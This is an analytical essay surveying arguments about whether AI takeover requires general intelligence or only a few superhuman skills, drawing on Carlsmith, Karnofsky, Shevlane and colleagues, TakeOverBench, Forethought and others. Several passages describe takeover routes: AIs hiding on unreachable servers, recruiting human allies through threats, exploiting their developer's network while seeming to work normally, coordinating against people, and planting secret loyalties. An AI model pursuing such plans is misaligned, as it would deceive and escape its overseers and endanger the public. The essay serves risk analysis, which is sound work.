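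The system also needs to connect what it knows about different subjects. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo could plan only in terms of legal moves on the board. A general system with the same goal might notice that its opponent was a person, learn that people play worse when they are tired, and find an internet service to telephone him in the middle of the night. Two separate programs, one that knew only about telephones and one that knew only about sleep, would not find this plan unless something combined their knowledge.

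The researcher Paul Christiano thinks Soares exaggerates the link between wanting things and completing long tasks. In the comments on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he agrees that more powerful systems are more likely to behave as if they want things. But Soares had mentioned the task of writing a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing, and Christiano replies that an author can decide what will happen, write it down, and then add hints of it while writing. A long task may therefore break into short steps that don't require stubbornly pursuing a distant goal.

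This answer works for novels because nobody is trying to stop the novelist from finishing. It would apply to a takeover only if the plan were so quick or so well hidden that opponents had no chance to respond. A system with a fixed set of skills could then succeed before anyone found the gaps in them. An AI system therefore needs generality most when the struggle is long or when it has no human allies to cover its weaknesses.

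### Training for usefulness

Companies could avoid building a generalist if they could get everything they wanted from systems trained for one task at a time. Ngo calls this the task-based approach. He compares it to electricity, which can power almost anything, but someone still has to design each appliance. Examples include programs that mastered Go or the video game StarCraft through huge amounts of practice. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns new tasks with little or no specific training by reusing what it learned elsewhere. Ngo's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word of a text. It then set records on several other language tests without being trained for them.

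These are two ends of a spectrum. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, trained only against itself but then played people, whose styles differed from its own. One could call that a single task, or two tasks with some generalisation between them. Developers of current language models mix the approaches by training the models broadly on text and then on particular tasks, such as programming.

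Ngo expected task-based training to work well wherever data is plentiful, perhaps automating most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics, but he did not expect it to produce a good chief executive. Setting a company's strategy or choosing whom to hire depends on its industry, culture and competitors, and on how all of these will change. There are far too few chief executives for a system to learn the job from examples, and a realistic simulation would be nearly impossible to build. It would be easier to train a system on other tasks with more data until it acquires planning and learning skills that carry over to running a company. Ngo was sceptical of the opposing view in Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, that task-based methods could reach superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks.

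A system that can run a company has to understand people, make plans that last for years and cope with rivals. It could use the same skills against its owners, even though they only wanted higher profits. Yudkowsky compares hoping to avoid this to asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Steering, braking and reading the road are the same whatever the colour, so the designers would have to add a restriction to stop the system from driving red cars, and that restriction might fail.

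Yudkowsky accepts that other tasks are less closely related. He writes that it would be just as silly to say that only a fully general mind could play noughts and crosses, and superhuman Go turned out not to need general AI either. The serious disagreements are about tasks in between, such as whether a superhuman engineer could know little about human psychology, or whether a system that only makes predictions could be hard to turn into one that acts. He thinks much of the dispute about AI risk comes from different beliefs about how closely related such abilities are.

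Hacking has provided some evidence for this view. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and limited access to it because of its skill at finding security flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, not from training on security tasks, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

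The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) questions that account. It suggests that most of the improvement in hacking probably came from explicit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, rather than from a research breakthrough or a larger round of general training. If that training included security tasks, Anthropic trained the skill deliberately. Even if it did not, writing software and finding flaws in it are closely related skills. Evidence for the general claim would be stronger if training in coding also made a model much better at persuasion or at designing pathogens.

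### What the position predicts

If general capability is what makes AI dangerous, narrow systems should rarely cause catastrophes, however good they are at their tasks. Once a system is general enough, several dangers should appear within a short time. Safety measures that depend on leaving out one competency, such as building an AI scientist with no grasp of politics, should be hard to maintain.

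*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, whose author does not claim to speak for Yudkowsky or Soares, takes this argument furthest. It treats generality as something a system either has or lacks, and expects no truly transformative abilities from systems that lack it. On this view, a system that was a genius engineer would also be a genius schemer. Yudkowsky and Soares accept degrees of generality, so they do not need this assumption. Soares still expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which AI systems begin to work very well in domains far from their training. He notes that the records for how fast and how high animals could travel rose sharply once humans arrived.

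*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) argues that AI shows no such bend, describing progress towards general AI as fast but smooth, with language models improving steadily after GPT-3. Hacking skill also seems to have grown quickly rather than appeared all at once, going from beginners' tasks to attacks on networks over two years. This gradual growth counts against the binary version, because a serious danger in one area arrived before any system could take over the world. It fits better with the version that allows degrees, since the model that alarmed its makers had broad abilities and was not built only for hacking.

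Ngo is less sure than Yudkowsky that AI will become dangerous at about the same time as it becomes able to do groundbreaking science. He agrees that a system with that ability would not be narrow by present standards, but thinks it might be much better at science than at gaining power. Evolution shaped humans more for building societies than for mathematics, so they came to dominate the planet without solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. An AI with the opposite balance could do a great deal of useful scientific work before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky expects that period to be short or absent, because he thinks intelligence and the pursuit of goals are very closely linked.

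A comment on Soares's essay points out that matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, yet people who learned to produce vast amounts of energy did not learn to produce vast amounts of matter, because making even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. Scientific skill and skill at pursuing goals might likewise share a deep structure and still arrive decades apart. Soares's case for a sharp turn depends on the two also being closely linked in practice.

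He acknowledges that his view is hard to test, because most of the advance warning he expects is evidence that people have already seen. He writes that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Seeing AI systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn might also change it, although he cannot say in advance which thresholds.

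## The case that a few superhuman competencies are enough

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the nature of intelligence and work towards the danger, while other writers start from the power an attacker would need. Seizing a country or killing millions of people takes some mixture of money, weapons, information and helpers, and an AI system might get these with only a handful of skills, even if it were bad at teaching children, diagnosing rashes or writing novels. If so, the specialist described earlier could be dangerous without gaining other skills, especially if people do the parts it does badly.

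### Tasks that confer power

In his report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith defines "advanced capability" as outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power. His examples are research, hacking, persuasion, engineering, and business, military and political strategy, among others. A system that was better than the best humans at hacking and engineering would qualify even if it could not persuade anyone. Carlsmith also counts a group of smaller systems that work together, provided that they almost fully automate the tasks in question.

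Carlsmith deliberately sets a low bar to include every system whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously. Some systems that clear it might not be very threatening, alone or together. The tasks that confer power also change with technology. Hacking became one of them once banks and armies came to depend on computers. If he had to name a precise threshold, Carlsmith would choose a far more general one, at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he does not think a takeover requires that much. In a footnote, he allows that his background worry about creating agents much more intelligent than people may apply only to systems that automate human thinking more fully than his definition requires.

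Advanced capability is only one of three properties that Carlsmith's argument requires. Another is agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans that achieve objectives. AlphaZero does this, but a language model that writes a business plan on request does not, unless it writes the plan in order to achieve some objective. The third is strategic awareness, which requires a model of the world broad and accurate enough to include what the system would gain from power over people. AlphaGo lacked this awareness because its model covered only the Go board. A strategically aware system could work out about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

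A system with all three properties needs to excel at only a few tasks, but it has to understand the world about as well as people do, at least where power is concerned. In 2021 Carlsmith thought it about 65 per cent likely that building such systems would be possible and affordable before 2070. He also expected many systems to lack planning or strategic awareness, since work such as translation or classifying proteins did not seem to need them. A protein-design program without these properties would not attempt a takeover, however good it was, although people could use it to do harm.

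### Automating science and technology

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AI narrower than AGI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He thinks it would only need to automate one area of work, namely everything people do to advance science and technology. He calls this PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement".

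PASTA could be a collection of systems, none of which would need to be general. Developers might train some to write papers and others to design manufacturing processes or criticise blueprints. Further systems could learn to judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and their judgments would help train the paper-writing systems. "Manager" systems would divide up the work.

Karnofsky expects that AI systems that did all the work of research would speed it up enormously, because the supply of human minds limits how fast it can go. The systems could also find cheaper ways to make more AI systems, which would have more ideas, and so on. They would not have to be better than human researchers to have this effect. They might invent dangerous technologies, such as devastating bioweapons or robot armies, which people could use for their own purposes. The systems might also have objectives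 that their developers never intended, and pursue them by outsmarting people, outnumbering them or hacking critical systems.

The argument requires a broader range of abilities than it first appears to. Karnofsky explains that computers did not set off such a loop in the past because people still had to do some of the steps. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 when AI does 90 per cent of the work and 100 when it does 99 per cent. To remove the limit, PASTA would have to cover every step, including choosing what to study, arranging experiments and managing the project. Karnofsky also suggests that AI systems might acquire generic human abilities, such as learning from textbooks, and then learn science as a student does. Systems that could learn chemistry this way could probably also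 learn unrelated subjects, such as tax law.

PASTA could still lack many skills, such as winning elections or commanding troops. Even without full automation, a tenfold speedup in weapons research would be alarming.

### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky makes a different argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He describes Bostrom's cognitive superpowers but says the danger does not rely on them, because AI systems no more capable than people could win a conflict with humanity if there were enough of them.

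Karnofsky's example begins around 2036 with a system that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using published estimates of both, he calculates that the computers used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. This would be more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could research how to run more copies on the same hardware, until they numbered in the billions.

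Karnofsky argues that the AIs would guard against people switching off their servers by looking for computers out of people's reach before doing anything openly hostile. They might use threats or promises of good treatment later to recruit human allies who would rent property and servers for them. They might also find security holes in their own company's network and use its machines for their own ends while appearing to work normally. From such a base they could build weapons or take over other people's equipment. He compares them to a population that avoids doomed uprisings against its government and waits until it can win.

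In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives similar figures with an earlier date. He expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million instances would do the thinking of 10 to 100 million people, although the physical world would sometimes slow them down. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* replies to Karnofsky that his conclusion is plausible but probably does not depend on such large numbers.

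The argument depends much more on the AIs working together. Karnofsky asks his readers to assume that they do, and leaves the reasons to other essays. If half of them sided with humans, or just kept doing their jobs, their numbers would matter much less. He dismisses the hope that rival companies' systems would keep each other in check because AIs with goals unlike ours might all coordinate against us, but this again assumes that the AIs would work together.

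Karnofsky's argument also gives little support to the idea that a few skills are enough, because each copy is a generalist that can do any job a remote worker can. He doesn't require AI to be superhuman in anything except its numbers, but he does require it to be general. Carlsmith's definition requires superhuman ability but not generality.

### Nine dangerous capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists capabilities that could lead to extreme harm and recommends that developers check new models for them. The 21 researchers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. The paper suggests a threshold for extreme harm of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That number of deaths is well below the several million that Chin gives for a catastrophe.

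Five of the nine capabilities are useful for attacking or influencing people. Cyber-offense covers finding and exploiting security flaws, evading defenders once inside a network, and inserting subtle bugs into code for later use. Deception includes predicting how a lie will affect someone and keeping track of what to withhold. Persuasion and manipulation means changing people's beliefs or getting them to do things they otherwise would not, including unethical things. Political strategy means gaining and using influence where many groups compete. Weapons acquisition means obtaining existing weapons or contributing to new ones.

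The other four would help a system extend its reach or escape control. AI development is skill at building new AI systems or adapting existing ones for dangerous tasks. Long-horizon planning is skill at making plans with many steps and changing them when something goes wrong. A model with situational awareness can tell whether it is being trained, tested or used normally, and has information about itself, such as which company trained it and who has administrative access. Self-proliferation covers several skills, including breaking out of the computer where the model runs, earning money, renting computing power and running many other AI systems.

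Shevlane and colleagues expect the worst risks to come from several of these capabilities combined, and they call for research into which combinations are most dangerous. They do not say how much of each would be needed, so the list is not a minimal set. They also leave out abilities that are useful for almost everything, such as understanding text and browsing the internet, even though an attack might well require them. A reader who sees only the nine headings could therefore underestimate what else the system must be able to do.

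### Which capabilities for which takeover?

In January 2026 two campaigning organisations, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, tried to go beyond listing dangerous capabilities and identify specific combinations of them. Their website, TakeOverBench, describes four ways AI might take over and links each to the capabilities it would require, using the categories of Shevlane and colleagues.

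| Takeover scenario | Capabilities required | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses weapons of mass destruction | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offense, self-proliferation and three others | 7 |
| AI uses persuasion and manipulation | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offense, self-proliferation and two others | 6 |
| AI improves itself | AI development | 1 |
| AIs in powerful positions collude | Long-horizon planning, situational awareness, political strategy | 3 |

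Pages such as *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* claim that a scenario of the kind they describe becomes possible once AI systems have all the capabilities listed for it. They also say that nobody can predict exactly how a takeover would unfold.

The two shortest lists are short for different reasons. The colluding AIs do not need to hack anything because people have already given them powerful positions. The self-improving AI needs only one competency at the start because it is supposed to acquire the others later, as in Bostrom's account. Neither list shows that an AI could take over the world with so few skills if its other abilities stayed weak and people stayed in charge of everything important.

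The site measures progress on each capability with an existing test, though some of the tests are loose matches. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* lists ForecastBench, a test of skill at predicting events, as the measure of political strategy, but a good forecaster of elections may not know how to win one. For persuasion, the site uses MakeMeSay, a game in which one player tries to get another to say a secret word.

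It is also hard to say what score would be dangerous. For planning, the site uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, based on how long a task takes a human expert. At first, a score of 100 per cent meant that a model succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 8 hours. METR's Thomas Kwa objected in a comment on the announcement that METR did not consider 8 hours enough for a takeover. He offered 40 hours as a working lower bound, then called it an initial guess at a warning threshold. One of his reasons was that people can hardly start a viable company with plans that take only a week of work. The site adopted the 40-hour standard a few days later. This change would have lowered the score of a model that could manage 4.8-hour tasks from 60 to 12 per cent, even though its planning ability was the same.

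Otto (2026) writes in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* that takeover scenarios are "currently hardly scientifically analysed", that nobody knows what level of capability would make a takeover possible, and that a score of 100 per cent does not mean that one will happen. The Existential Risk Observatory has since begun a systematic review with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute. According to the project page, *Solving the Right Problem*, the field still lacks a consolidated overview of how people think AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The table is best read as a set of hypotheses. It is useful because it is specific enough for someone to argue that an entry is missing or unnecessary.

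### People who supply the rest

Shevlane and colleagues note that a model may not need every capability itself, since its user, hired workers or other AI systems can provide some of them. A system may therefore be dangerous even if its own level *cᵢ* is below the required level *mᵢ* in some competencies. Let *hᵢ* be the user's level. If each task goes to the user or the system, whichever is better at it, the pair can cause the catastrophe when max(*cᵢ*, *hᵢ*) ≥ *mᵢ* for every competency in the set.

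The imagined catastrophe requires 9 in hacking, 9 in persuasion and 5 in planning. The specialist fails alone because it scores 2 in planning, but with a criminal who scores 6 in planning, it meets all three requirements. The generalist still fails with the same partner, because neither scores above 6 in hacking unless the criminal is also a brilliant hacker. The specialist can therefore be more dangerous to sell to the public than the generalist, even though it is no threat by itself.

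The formula somewhat overstates what attackers can do. It assumes that they understand the AI's output well enough to use it, and that someone who needs help can tell good advice from bad. It also leaves out requirements other than skill, such as equipment, money and time.

The usual examples are biological attacks and cyberattacks. Transformer predicts that if progress stays uneven, the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. The article also points out that people disagree about what would count as AGI, which makes it easy to put off thinking about dangers that supposedly depend on it.

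*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is more cautious about how far expertise alone would get an attacker. It points out that entire hacking operations take place online, while most other dangerous projects do not. AI can give sophisticated laboratory guidance, but an attacker would still need biological materials and physical experiments to make and distribute a pathogen. AI can also produce propaganda in bulk, but someone has to find an audience for it. One superhuman competency is therefore more likely to be enough in hacking than in biology. Hacking is not necessarily the greater danger, though, because a successful biological attack might kill far more people.

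A catastrophe also need not be intentional. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, includes wars in its survey of how people might misuse very powerful AI, and rates their severity as high and their plausibility as moderate. AI could help to start a war by enabling destabilising new weapons, or by automating military command so that a false alarm leads to an attack. Governments already have armies, so AI would only have to make war more likely or more destructive.

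### Thresholds for one domain at a time

If a single competency can be enough for catastrophe, developers can watch for each one separately. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed a set of "tripwire" capabilities, meant to signal that a developer needs stronger safeguards. It sorted them into four domains of risk and said these covered nearly all the tripwires others had suggested by then.

One tripwire is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. Another is the ability to help a moderately resourced state programme deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind than it otherwise could. A state's scientists already know most of what a non-expert would have to ask, so a model that greatly helps the non-expert might be useless to them. A tripwire therefore has to specify the user as well as the capability. For persuasion,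 the proposed tripwire is a dramatic increase in how much influence a professional campaign gets for its money.

Tripwires of this sort are more practical than a threshold based on general capability because testers can check for them without first agreeing on what AGI is. But checking one domain at a time can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose the alarm for each competency sounds at a score of 9. A system that scores 8 in hacking, persuasion and planning would set off none of the alarms, yet it might be more dangerous than the specialist, which would set off two. Shevlane and colleagues advise looking at the whole profile, and treating a model as highly dangerous if its profile would be enough to cause extreme harm were it misused or given the wrong goals.

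### Persuasion tools and human proxies

Persuasion differs from the other competencies because someone who is good enough at it can get other people to provide everything else. In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) considered what might happen if AI became very good at changing minds without becoming generally intelligent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's copy of the essay gives six examples of persuasion tools, including "analyzers", which would apply political campaigns' existing methods of testing and audience research to many more kinds of content, and "feeders", which choose the information that people see each day.

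Kokotajlo worried more about people using the tools on themselves and their friends than about somebody hypnotising the public. A political or religious movement would use them to make its members more committed, and the members would welcome it. Each group would become harder to argue with, and ideologies whose supporters controlled the technology platforms would have a large advantage. People would then find it harder to cooperate against any danger, including those from AI, and the risk of war or revolution might rise. He expected this to happen slowly, while defenses also improved, and to moderately reduce society's ability to form accurate beliefs.

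The essay's full title raised the possibility of an "AI takeover without AGI or agency", but Kokotajlo later wrote that this part of the title had been a mistake. He tried to imagine a case that would fit it. In his story, some people program a persuasion tool to promote paperclips, try it on themselves as a joke, and become so devoted to paperclips that they conquer the world to make more of them. Humans would do all the planning, fighting and research, but their goal would have come from a machine. He called this story extremely unrealistic and agreed with a reader that people promoting paperclips would lose to people promoting ideas that humans already find attractive.

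The retraction seems right. A tool with no goals can make existing movements stronger, but it does not take control of anything. Another reader of the essay thought one could argue that a narrow AI with goals could take over, but did not see why one without goals would want to.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a power-seeking AI only moderately better than humans at persuasion could pick several ambitious people and help them try to take over a country, dropping those who failed and backing those who made progress. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon show that a person can gain that much power, and Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his chance. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build almost anything, so an AI working through a dictator could have people build whatever it needed to stop depending on humans. The leaders of AI companies would be obvious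 early targets for persuasion because their products reach so many people.

The author was answering a friend who thought that societies, unlike computers, adapt to new threats. The historical examples are weaker evidence than they look, because for every Lenin many would-be revolutionaries failed. The author replies that an AI could back many people at once. But choosing among dozens of conspirators, waiting years for a crisis and keeping the scheme secret takes patience and judgement as well as charm. An AI that specialised in persuasion would be very good at winning people over but would lose track of the plan it needed them for.

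In the comments, one reader asks what such an AI would do with power if it could not run a civilisation without people. Another replies that it would convince everybody that AI was safe, speed up robot production and take over when the robots were ready. In that scenario, the AI uses persuasion to gain time while people build the competencies it lacks. A third reader doubts that superhuman persuasion will come early, because evolution has had a long time to make humans good at persuading each other but has hardly prepared them for mathematics.

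### Coups

Seizing power in one country is easier for someone already near the top. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company might use AI to stage a coup, even in an established democracy. Such people already have authority, contacts and access to important systems, but they lack enough followers. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers who may refuse to obey.

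AI could free leaders from depending on human followers by replacing them. If the robots in an army and the software in a ministry obeyed only the president, a mutiny or a general strike would be much less effective. The head of an AI company could also order its systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later generations, including some used by the army. Security tests might not find it.

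A small group might instead have sole use of AI with exceptional skill at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking. This route is closest to the idea that a few competencies are enough. A group with strong hacking systems, for instance, could take over military robots the state had already deployed. It would not have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. The plotters would supply the plan, and their rivals would have no comparable system for defense.

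Forethought's report, however, is about systems that surpass the best human experts in every area that matters for seizing power, including public administration and the control of military systems, and that can also do physical work. It does not present this as a danger from narrow AI. Replacing an army and a civil service takes very broad ability. Forethought also expects that once AI can do AI research by itself, all the relevant capabilities may appear at around the same time. The list of domains is short because seizing power is a specific goal, so its length is little evidence of how narrow the systems would be.

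### Does planning bring generality back?

Long-horizon planning appears in three of TakeOverBench's four scenarios. Shevlane and colleagues define it as planning within and across many domains, adjusting to unexpected obstacles or adversaries, and doing so in novel settings without much trial and error. A system that can do all this has most of what people mean by general capability. A critic can therefore argue that a short list that includes long-horizon planning already requires general capability, and that the other entries only describe how a general system would use it.

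The criticism applies more to some entries than to others. Situational awareness, as Shevlane and colleagues define it, is mostly a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings. A model that was good only at programming might be able to identify the company that trained it and detect when it was being tested. Carlsmith's strategic awareness is much more demanding because it requires a realistic picture of what power over people would bring. Planning can also be narrow. AlphaZero plans many moves ahead with no knowledge of anything beyond its games. But most plans for a takeover would be broad, because they would have to deal with banks, police, power supplies and human friendships all at once.

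Defenders can reply that the system only needs to plan as well as an ordinary person. In the story that Bostrom borrows from Yudkowsky, a superhuman protein designer needs only human cunning to get its vials mixed. On the earlier scale, such a takeover might require 9 in one or two competencies and 5 in everything else. Defenders who reply this way give up the claim that a truly narrow system could take over, but they can still argue that AI could become dangerous well before it is superhuman at most things, which matters for timing.

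A system may also make up for a weakness with a strength. The first chess programs to beat the best grandmasters probably judged positions less well than their opponents did, but they could calculate far more moves. An AI with poor judgement about people might try a thousand approaches at once and keep the ones that work. But in 2023 an amateur beat one of the strongest Go programs by exploiting a blind spot that no good human player has. People resisting a takeover might find similar blind spots in an AI.

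How much planning an AI takeover requires also depends on how much people have already handed over to AI systems. In Karnofsky's story, companies and armies use AI systems everywhere because it is profitable, and the systems mostly behave well until an opportunity comes. They need to recognise the opportunity and act together, but they do not need a long secret campaign to gain access first. A system that would fail if it tried this in 2026 might therefore succeed once the world depended on it.

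Transformer warns about narrow AI but still holds that loss of control requires AGI. Carlsmith can disagree only because he counts planning and strategic awareness separately from advanced capability. If those two count as part of general capability, his view is fairly close to Transformer's.

The self-improvement scenario is the only one in the table without planning on its list. It needs a system that is excellent at AI development but poor at planning, at least at first. Shevlane and colleagues define AI development to include building new AI systems from scratch, which takes human teams months of choosing experiments, dealing with failures and deciding what to try next. A system that could do all of this alone would already be planning over long periods in one field. Otherwise, people would have to run the project, and they would have the chance to notice what the system was building.

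## Kelly and Pinker: intelligence as many separate abilities

Yudkowsky and Soares treat general capability as something an AI system can have more or less of. Kevin Kelly and Steven Pinker instead see a mind as a bundle of abilities with no common measure, so they think "smarter than humans" does not describe anything an AI system could become. If they are right, many warnings about superintelligence concern something that cannot exist, although an AI system with a dangerous mix of abilities still could.

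### Kelly's case against a ladder of minds

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog, The Technium, Kelly objects to Bostrom's drawing of intelligence as a line with a small animal near one end and a genius near the other. Such a line is easy to extend, which makes intelligence seem like loudness, a single quantity that AI only needs more of to surpass people.

Kelly compares the line to the picture of evolution as a ladder with humans on the top rung. He prefers a chart that puts the earliest life at the centre of a disk and all living species around the rim. Humans share the rim with cockroaches, ferns and bacteria, whose ancestors have reproduced successfully for just as long. He thinks there is no ladder of minds either. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because zoologists have many measures of animal thinking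 rather than a single one. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns. Kelly calls this a "superpower", in a looser sense than Bostrom's, and says it comes with other abilities that are weaker than ours.

The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because species with equally long ancestries can still differ in ability, as cheetahs and sloths do in speed. The lack of a single measure of intelligence is a better argument, but it shows only that some minds are hard to rank, since people who cannot say whether a dolphin is smarter than a parrot can still say that a gorilla is smarter than a clam.

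Kelly expects artificial minds to be as varied as animal ones. Engineers learned to fly with propellers and fixed wings, which no bird has. He thinks they will likewise invent ways of thinking that no animal has, and combine them into systems that solve problems people cannot. But he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". Machines as a class can outrun and outlift a person, yet after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

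Kelly's reason is a rule from engineering: "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." A Swiss army knife, for example, does many jobs passably but none very well. Kelly applies the rule to people too, and regards the human mind as specialised, having evolved to keep a single species alive on this planet.

He also doubts that engineers could copy human thinking onto computers and then speed it up. In theory any general-purpose computer can run any computation, but only with unlimited memory and time. Kelly concludes that only something very like brain tissue could think like a human at a human pace. He also expects intelligence to have limits, because physical quantities such as temperature and speed do. He asks why people could not already be at the maximum, but gives no evidence that they are.

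### Can a machine be better at everything?

Kelly's rule holds between designs that have the same resources. Suppose a designer has 100 units of computing power to divide among ten abilities, and each ability improves with the power behind it. Giving each ability ten units makes a generalist. Putting all 100 into hacking makes a specialist that is better than the generalist at hacking but worse at everything else. Another designer, with 2,000 units, can put 200 into every ability, and this generalist beats the first designer's specialist even at hacking. The rule still holds, because the second designer's machine would hack better if all 2,000 units had gone into hacking. But the rule only compares a machine with others its designer could have built, so it doesn't show how the machine compares with people.

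The example assumes that abilities conflict only by competing for resources. The functions of a physical tool often conflict in other ways. For example, each blade added to a pocket knife makes it clumsier to hold. Software has less of this problem, because a system can call one program to play chess and another to translate without the two interfering.

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten writes that superintelligence could exist even if all of Kelly's claims were true, because it only has to outperform people. He gives the example of a center fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit. Every major league center fielder is better than Felten at all of these, and so is a better center fielder than he is, however the skills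 are weighted. An AI system could likewise outrank people by being better at every ability.

One of his readers objected that people know which skills a center fielder needs but have no such list for intelligence. Without a list, it would be hard to confirm that a system had surpassed people in every ability. This difficulty matters less for judging danger, since an attacker needs only the abilities that the attack requires.

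*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, by the blogger Kaura, attributes many of the human mind's limits to biology. A larger brain uses more energy and gives off more heat, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Smaller neurons could sit closer together and communicate faster, but human neurons are already close to the size at which they start to fire at random. Evolution also selected people for having children and getting along in groups, where being likeable may help more than being right. An AI system need not have these limits, and even with fixed resources it could trade away abilities that people cannot do without.

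Kaura was also responding to Erik Hoel, who had developed Kelly's argument on his blog. Hoel pictures mental abilities as sliders, mostly linked so that raising one lowers another, and points to savants who excel at one thing and struggle with others. Kaura replies that in most people, strength in one ability goes with strength in others, and that some savants show no obvious deficit. An AI system might also be able to switch off a way of thinking that interfered with its current task, whereas a person whose good memory hinders creativity cannot temporarily suppress that memory.

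Hoel hopes that specialist AI systems would keep a generalist in check. Simple arithmetic supports this, since 2,000 units devoted to defending networks should beat 200 devoted to attacking them. But Kaura points out that people would have to know which specialists they needed, and an advanced generalist might build specialists better than people can. This worry is greatest when one system is far ahead of all others. If several developers have systems of similar strength, defenders can use one of them to build the specialists they need.

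### Pinker's gadgets and Aaronson's Einstein

Pinker reached a similar position from his definition of intelligence, which was something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". He gave it in a June 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published the exchange as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Under this definition, whether a strategy is intelligent depends on both the goal and the environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules.

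Pinker continued that a system's goals have to come from outside it and that no physical system can know everything about its world, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected no all-purpose algorithm and no existential threat, "just better and better gadgets". People want a good self-driving car and a good translator, he argued, and don't care whether the best driver would also be a good babysitter. In an earlier essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he had called intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each with the knowledge to pursue certain goals in a certain domain.

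Andrew Gauthier, a reader of Aaronson's blog, noticed that the argument confuses a strategy with the system that produces it. A strategy may suit only one rulebook, but a coach can read the other rulebook and devise a new strategy. Pinker's definition doesn't limit how many goals and environments one system can handle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use almost the same definition to explain general intelligence, with a system being more general the wider the range of goals and environments it can handle.

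Aaronson said he had no definition of superintelligence, but he described a machine that he thought nearly everyone would call superintelligent. It would say whatever Albert Einstein would say, but think a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If thinking is a kind of computation, an exact simulation of Einstein's brain could do this, so the idea contains no contradiction. Aaronson then added equally fast versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He used the example only to show that whether superintelligence is achievable is an engineering question, and did not expect anyone to build AI this way.

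Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In politics, Einstein had said that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and a machine that reached the same conclusion in seconds would be no wiser. Pinker also doubted that speed would help much with science. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so finding the right one depends on searching in the right places. If each extra element in a theory doubles the number of candidates, a machine that checks them a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more elements in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. He added that experiments would still take just as long.

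In the comments, Aaronson accused Pinker of a "switcheroo", arguing that the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for looking in the right places before the machine speeds him up. Ernest Davis, the critic of Bostrom, proposed speeding up a mediocre physicist from 1910 who rejected relativity and atoms, which would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. Davis also thought nobody could be confident about how much more a faster Einstein would have discovered after general relativity. Aaronson thought it radical to claim that a thousand extra years would have added little.

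Aaronson is right about the search, but Pinker's remark about politics unintentionally illustrates how uneven a machine's abilities could be. A machine could be brilliant at physics and naive about world affairs, and its opinions on world government would not matter to someone who wanted to use it to develop new weapons.

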